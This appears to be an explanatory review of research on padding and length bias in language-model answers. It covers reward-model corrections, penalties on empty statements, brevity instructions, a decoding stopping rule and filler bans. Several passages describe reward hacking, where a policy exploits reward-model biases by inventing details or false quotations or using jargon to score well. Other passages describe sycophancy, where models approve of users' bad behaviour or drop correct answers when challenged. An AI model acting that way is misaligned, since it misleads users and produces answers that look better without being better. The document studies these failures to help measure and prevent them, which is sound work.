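A benchmark that looks only at rankings also cannot detect changes in the scale of the scores. Doubling every score leaves the order of the answers unchanged, but it has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving $\beta$, so the policy moves further from the reference model.

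The theorem shows that a fixed test can fail to distinguish these outcomes, but such tests can still be useful. The paper cites an experiment with ten reward models in which benchmark accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.61 with how well policies did after PPO training. There is also an exception when the fixed answers come from the reference model, because a tester who knows $\beta$ can then estimate the outcome by giving more weight to the answers that the trained policy would favour. This estimate becomes unreliable if the policy favours answers that the reference model rarely writes.

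A second theorem shows that a tester can distinguish the outcomes by comparing answers from two policies, one trained with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, if they measure the answers' true quality and every other unwanted feature. The proof is short because these quantities define the outcomes. The theorem is harder to apply, since no one can list every unwanted feature or measure true quality perfectly. A test of length, confidence and flattery can rule out a shift between those features, but it would miss any increase in jargon.

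### Testing published corrections again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two published corrections for length bias. They generated 64 answers to each prompt with a small Llama model and used five reward models to select the best, before and after each correction.

One method, by Zeyu Huang and colleagues, estimates how scores rise with length across a set of answers and subtracts that trend. On AlpacaEval prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between length and score from 0.316 to 0.037. But that figure pools answers to different questions, and among answers to the same question the average strength rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For the smallest Skywork model, the correlation went from +0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones. AllenAI's model also chose correct solutions to school mathematics problems less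 often, with its accuracy falling from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

The other method, which Fein and colleagues used to remove the direction for length from a reward model's hidden state, did better. With four of the five reward models, the corrected choices won 51.5 to 54.4 per cent of length-controlled comparisons with the original choices, but with AllenAI's model they won only 46.2 per cent. The researchers can't say whether the failures were substitutions or overcorrections, because they didn't measure the other unwanted features in this experiment.

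Their review of 30 published corrections found the same gap. None reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere or overcorrecting:

| Evidence about the trained or selected answers | Number of works |
|---|---|
| True quality fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| True quality improved, but the work didn't report the necessary measurements of other unwanted features | 12 |
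| No measurement of the change in true quality | 13 |

The evidence for two of the five works in the first row comes from the new tests just described. None of the 30 works measured confidence in a trained policy's answers. The review therefore shows that substitution could have gone unnoticed, but not how often it happened. No one seems to have published a reply to the paper yet.

### Length and agreement with the user

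A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They used only posts where other users had judged the poster to be at fault.

Responses that endorsed the behaviour of the post's author were 124.5 characters shorter on average, after the researchers accounted for differences between models and posts. This may be because explaining what someone did wrong takes more words than approving of it. The simple verdicts that the models gave in reply to a separate prompt were not reliably linked to the length of the full response.

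A penalty on length could therefore favour approval over criticism, but this analysis used only existing responses. In the GRPO experiment, the researchers measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user questioned it. The rate was 58, 65 and then 60 per cent as the penalty increased, and the changes were not statistically significant. Giving in to a challenge differs from approving of bad behaviour, so the two results are compatible.

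### Would a penalty on empty statements avoid this?

Penalising empty statements should discourage honest doubt less than penalising every token, because an accurate classifier would not count "I don't know whether the museum opens on Easter Monday" as empty. In the mathematical model above, confidence doesn't change if it is uncorrelated with the feature the developer penalises.

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) applies a similar idea to the reward model, training it on pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity. This comes closer to penalising padding than a per-token penalty does, but a policy could still exploit other biases in the reward model. No experiment seems to have tested whether penalising only empty statements prevents one bias from replacing another.

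Invented detail is probably the greatest risk. Vague statements are rarely false, so a policy that can no longer make them may make specific, false ones instead. The scores below are hypothetical, and both penalties are 0.6.

| Sentence | Reward model's score | With a penalty on empty statements | With a penalty on unsupported claims as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Opening hours on public holidays can depend on many factors." | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
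| "On Easter Monday it opens at ten." (invented) | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| "I don't know whether it opens on Easter Monday." | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Without either penalty, the vague sentence scores highest. When only emptiness is penalised, the invented opening time scores highest. The honest answer scores highest only when both penalties apply, and only if the classifier handles it correctly. If the classifier mislabels the admission of doubt as an empty statement, the honest answer falls to −0.7 and the vague sentence scores highest again.

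The reward model in the GRPO experiment seems to favour invented detail. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of it by Zifan Wang, Iván Arcuschin and Arthur Conmy, who compared answers with rewritten versions of the same length. Of the 17 features they tested, the reward model favoured ten that an LLM judge disfavoured, including made-up supporting details and a false quotation attributed to a named official. Wang and colleagues caution that a policy won't necessarily learn to exploit every such bias.

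Jargon could also increase, because technical wording can make an obvious point look informative, especially if the classifier relies on how surprising the text is. "Temporal access parameters may exhibit variability" gives a visitor no more information than "Opening hours can vary", but a classifier might not flag it.

### Testing the trained policy's own answers

A developer could test for these effects by training three policies from the same starting model: one without a penalty, one with a length penalty, and one with a penalty on empty statements. The developer would match the two penalised policies on average answer length, then give all three policies new questions to answer.

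| Feature that might increase | How to test for it |
|---|---|
| Unjustified confidence | Ask questions with known answers and compare the model's stated confidence with its accuracy |
| Invented detail | Ask about facts that the model has no way of knowing and count the specific claims it makes |
| Jargon | Have readers from outside the field mark terms that plain words could replace |
| Irrelevant facts | Have people mark which true statements help with the question |

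People should also count the empty statements that remain. Lamparth and colleagues recommend repeating such tests with at least two starting models from different families, since their first theorem shows that the same correction can help one model and harm another. If full training costs too much, a developer can have a model write many answers to each question, then compare the answers that score highest under the original and corrected rewards. This reveals less than full training because it can only find problems that already occur in the untrained model's answers.

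If the answers get worse, the researchers suggest repeating the test with a weaker penalty. An improvement at a lower strength would mean the original penalty was too strong. If quality falls at every strength, the penalty is probably removing something readers need, such as honest doubt that the classifier mislabeled as padding.

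## Instructions, published guidelines and decoding controls

Developers and users can also reduce padding without changing the reward, by telling the model what to write or by changing the procedure that picks each token.

### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. An early version included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits" among its default behaviours, according to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Thoroughness and efficiency often conflict. If a user asks about visiting a museum on Monday, an efficient reply might say only that it is closed that day, while a thorough one would add that it is also closed on Tuesday. Feiglin and colleagues note that the Model Spec sometimes favours longer answers that users can apply immediately. They think this fits GPT-5's tendency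 to attempt enormous outputs when asked.

Models don't always follow such guidelines. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) calls the Model Spec a "north star" and presents tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow it. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models with prompts based on guidelines from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and found consistent discrepancies between the models' behaviour and what the developers had pledged. That result concerns the guidelines in general, not length in particular.

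OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list several changes to ChatGPT in 2026 that target padding. A February update made it more reliable at putting the most important information first. Two updates in March reduced unnecessary caveats and teasers such as "You'll never believe…", and OpenAI promised "fewer overly long or bullet-heavy responses" from another in May. The entries give no measurements, so they are better evidence of what users complained about than of how much padding remains. According to an entry from June 2025, OpenAI released a version of o4-mini intended to improve the length of responses, but withdrew it within a week because automated monitoring detected more content flags. It is unclear from the entry whether the change in length caused the flags.

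ChatGPT users can choose a base style and tone, and adjust characteristics such as warmth and the use of emoji. Another setting controls how long a reasoning model thinks, which is not the same as how much it writes. Users can also request a particular answer length in the prompt.

### How well a request for brevity works

Poddar and colleagues tried several such requests in their study of answer lengths.

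| Addition to the prompt | Average reduction in length |
|---|---|
| "Only provide the minimal answer." | About 60% |
| A word limit predicted by a model trained on reference answers | 53% |
| A word limit taken from the answers to similar questions | About 38% |
| "Answer briefly." | About 38% |
| Ten similar questions with their answers, as examples | Very little |

The shorter answers matched the reference answers better. A much larger share of their wording appeared in the references, and they contained only slightly less of the references' wording than the longer answers did. But the references were short, averaging between 4 and 68 tokens depending on the dataset. The shorter answers therefore usually kept the direct answer, but this comparison can't establish whether they also kept useful explanations.

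The effect on content was uneven. When someone asked Gemma-2-9B how to play music from an iPhone on an LG television, the request for a minimal answer produced two sentences about AirPlay, including a warning that the television must support it. "Answer briefly" produced three steps, the first of which was to switch on Miracast, a standard that iPhones don't support. That answer still ended with an offer of detailed instructions. When the researchers told Gemma to leave out conversational remarks, it sometimes dropped explanations and helpful additions too.

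Feiglin and colleagues measured the loss of content more directly, on ordinary prompts. They added a fixed reminder to give "a concise, precise response without unnecessary elaboration", and checked how many answers their LLM judge still rated as full. These are the results for seven of their nine models:

| Model | Mean tokens, before and after | Full answers, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1,933 → 1,365 | 93.2% → 94.2% |
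| Claude Sonnet | 310 → 112 | 90.2% → 76.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 454 → 148 | 64.0% → 53.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 465 → 150 | 62.5% → 47.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,301 → 152 | 85.8% → 45.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 647 → 51 | 93.2% → 54.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 950 → 70 | 78.2% → 32.8% |

The models that shortened their answers most also had the largest drops in their share of full answers. Of the nine models, four shortened their answers by about two thirds, and their share of full answers fell by 11 to 16 percentage points. Four others shortened theirs by more than 85 per cent and lost 34 to 45 points. Nearly all of the loss came from full answers becoming partial ones, and the share of missing answers never rose by more than two points. A judge that associates length with completeness could have exaggerated the loss. Still, the same one-sentence instruction led Gemini to write 51 tokens and Claude 112, probably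 because "unnecessary" doesn't specify what the reader needs and each model interprets it differently.

### A word budget with a rule for stopping

In *Say Less, Mean Better*, Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026) combine a request for brevity with control over when the model stops. Their method, MinimalLM, needs no training.

MinimalLM's developers first looked for a way to avoid redundant passages during writing. A model chooses each token based on everything before it, so software can't skip a passage and continue as if the model had written it. Deleting the passage afterwards doesn't save the computation used to produce it. In a preliminary test, a signal for redundant content changed only 12 of 24,021 token choices. Stopping the answer at redundant content often lost useful information that would have come later. MinimalLM therefore controls only where the answer ends and doesn't try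 to recognise empty text.

It starts with an instruction of about 70 words to address every part of the request, put the most important information first, avoid repetition and keep the response to about 200 words.

A second control works while the model writes. At each step the model gives every possible next token a score, and one or more of these are stop tokens, which end the answer. In these experiments, the model always took the token with the highest score. At step $t$, MinimalLM changes a stop token's score from $z_t$ to

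$$\tilde z_t=z_t+b_t\,g_t\,w\,\ell(t)\,m_t,\qquad \ell(t)=\left(\frac{t-t_{\min}}{t_{\max}-t_{\min}}\right)^{1.5}$$

Here $m_t$ is the gap between the highest score and the best stop token's score, and $w$ is 1.1. The factor $g_t$ depends on how uncertain the model is about the next token. The length term $\ell(t)$ is 0 until $t_{\min}$ and 1 after $t_{\max}$. The gate $b_t$ is 1 where an answer can properly end, such as after a complete sentence or a closed block of code, and 0 elsewhere.

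Suppose the thresholds are 253 and 405 tokens and $g_t$ is 1. At token 329, halfway between them, the adjustment closes 39 per cent of the gap, so the model continues. From about token 396, the adjustment closes the whole gap, and the answer ends at the next complete sentence. An answer that keeps to 200 words will normally have finished by then, so the rule mainly affects answers that overrun. If an answer reaches the 1,024-token limit mid-sentence, a final check trims it back to the last complete sentence.

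Alyosify and colleagues tested the method on 330 questions with three small open models. They also tested versions with parts removed to see what each part contributed. Each version produced 990 answers, which another model, Phi-4, graded.

| Version | Score out of 10 | Tokens saved | Judged incomplete | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers | 8.42 | – | 14.7% | 5.7% |
| The instruction alone | 8.07 | 45.3% | 22.0% | 0.6% |
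| The stopping rule alone | 7.51 | 32.6% | 55.2% | 59.3% |
| Everything except the gate | 7.83 | 50.8% | 31.6% | 17.3% |
| Everything except the instruction | 8.22 | 19.8% | 21.7% | 0.3% |
| Full method | 8.04 | 47.6% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The instruction accounts for nearly all of the saving. The rest of the method adds 2.3 percentage points and prevents about six cut-off answers in 990. These additions help more when a model tends to exceed the word limit. With Mistral-7B, the instruction alone saved 17.5 per cent and the full method saved 23.1 per cent. With Qwen2.5-3B, the figures were 68.4 and 68.8 per cent.

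An answer can end with a complete sentence and still omit something the user asked for. Phi-4 marked 22.9 per cent of the full method's answers as incomplete, compared with 12.6 per cent of the ordinary ones, but it agreed poorly with human readers and reported too many omissions. People who inspected 24 of the shortened answers found none incomplete, though with so few answers the true rate could still be about one in ten.

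The shortened answers differed from the ordinary ones in content as well as padding. Cutting ordinary answers to the same length kept 58 per cent of their content, while MinimalLM's answers kept 37 per cent. The judge still preferred MinimalLM's answers, with an average score of 8.04 against 6.46, because an answer planned to be short is better than a long one cut off partway. In an example about type 2 diabetes, the short answer left out the advice to stop smoking and manage stress, and added a claim that genetics plays a role in about 30 per cent of cases and lifestyle explains the rest.

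A fixed word budget can lengthen an answer. In a separate comparison of subjects, which had only one mathematics question, Mistral's answer to that question grew from 183 tokens to 260, while its answer to a programming question shrank from 784 to 300.

### Does banning filler remove only filler?

A developer can forbid a phrase such as "Great question!", but Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026), in *One Token Away from Collapse*, found that such small restrictions can change the whole answer. They gave models 40 requests for explanations, advice or comparisons, with and without rules such as "Do not use any commas in your response." GPT-4o compared the two answers to each request and rated how thorough each was. With the rules, the average rating fell by 17 to 48 per cent across seven models, even though a thorough answer does not require commas.

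They also tested four rules that companies might actually use, on two of the models:

| Rule | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No greeting or conversational opening | −17.6% | −40.4% |
| Strictly professional tone | −12.6% | −20.2% |
| Cautious wording in place of definite claims | −26.4% | −26.8% |
| Plain language without jargon | −33.1% | −50.1% |

The rule against openings forbade phrases such as "Certainly!" and "Great question!" and told the model to start with the first substantive sentence. Qwen's average answer shrank from 448 words to 113. The greeting itself can explain only a handful of the 335 missing words. (Plain language is a less fair test, because leaving out technical detail was partly the point.)

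Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues think that these models learned a few templates for a thorough answer, and that forbidding a word or phrase can block the template. Several results support this. The model's internal state before it wrote the first token largely predicted the length of its answer. Base models showed only small and inconsistent effects. When models wrote freely and then rewrote the text without commas or without the word "the", they recovered most of the length. Llama's rewritten answers were 96 per cent as long as the originals, compared with 49 per cent when it followed the rule from the start. For Qwen, the figures were 59 and 13 per cent.

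Some of the lost text was useful. Ten people with scientific or technical training gave answers written under the word and punctuation bans lower ratings for coverage and helpfulness. They also rated these answers as less concise, although they were usually shorter. The raters had been told that a short response with little content is empty rather than concise.

The amount of information lost is harder to establish. GPT-4o listed the claims in a sample of unrestricted answers and found only 49.8 per cent of them in the restricted versions. But two unrestricted answers to the same question would also differ, and the researchers didn't measure by how much. Mistral's answers under a ban on lists were 5.5 per cent longer than its ordinary ones, yet contained only 59 per cent of the claims in the ordinary ones, so some of the apparent loss may be normal variation. The researchers also didn't count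 claims under the rule against openings. The evidence there is a judge's rating of thoroughness, and a few of the words missing from Qwen's answers may have been unnecessary.

For these two models, banning filler in the prompt also removed content that wasn't filler. Both are small and older than the assistants most people now use, but larger size didn't protect models in the tests with banned words and punctuation. A safer way to remove a stock opening is to let the model write it and have a program delete it from the finished text. This doesn't reduce computation, but it can't affect the sentences that follow.

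The study also found that the measured loss of quality depended on the grading method. When GPT-4o-mini graded Llama's answers one at a time, the restrictions seemed to lower quality by only 3.5 per cent, but in side-by-side comparisons the loss was 23.4 per cent. The small fall in MinimalLM's score, from 8.42 to 8.04, may also understate the loss, because Phi-4 appears to have graded each answer separately. Side-by-side ratings of thoroughness can overstate the loss, because they can favour detail that the reader didn't need.

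### Compared with training

An instruction is by far the easiest of these controls to adopt. It adds a few words to each request, and a developer can test it in an afternoon and withdraw it if it does harm. MinimalLM's stopping rule adds less than 0.8 per cent to the time per token, but it requires access to the model's token scores, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The rule also saves less time when a server processes requests in fixed batches, because each batch runs until its longest answer is finished. It cut the time for individual answers by 19 to 68 per cent, but the time for fixed batches by only 5 to 55 per cent.

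Training a model to be brief takes more resources at the start than instructing it to be, but the instruction then doesn't have to be repeated in each prompt. Training can also be more consistent, but isn't always. After Poddar and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-3-mini on short answers written by people, its answers became about 25 per cent longer relative to the references. They suspect that the training disrupted the model's ability to stop.

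Training with a mild length penalty can also preserve content better. GR³, which multiplies the reward by a length factor, kept chat answers short without lowering their scores, whereas most models gave fewer full answers with Feiglin's reminder. The comparison somewhat favours GR³, because GR³ mainly stopped answers from growing during training, while the reminder cut them below their usual length. A stronger penalty in training made a Llama model worse at trivia and more confident.

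Instructions can describe the reader, an advantage that a general reward can't easily match. A pharmacist who asks about ibuprofen can add, "I'm a pharmacist, so leave out what the drug is for," while a teenager can ask for that explanation. Each request indicates which statements would be empty for that person, rather than how many words to write. Poddar and colleagues leave adapting answers to individual users for future work, and the other experiments used the same instruction for every reader.
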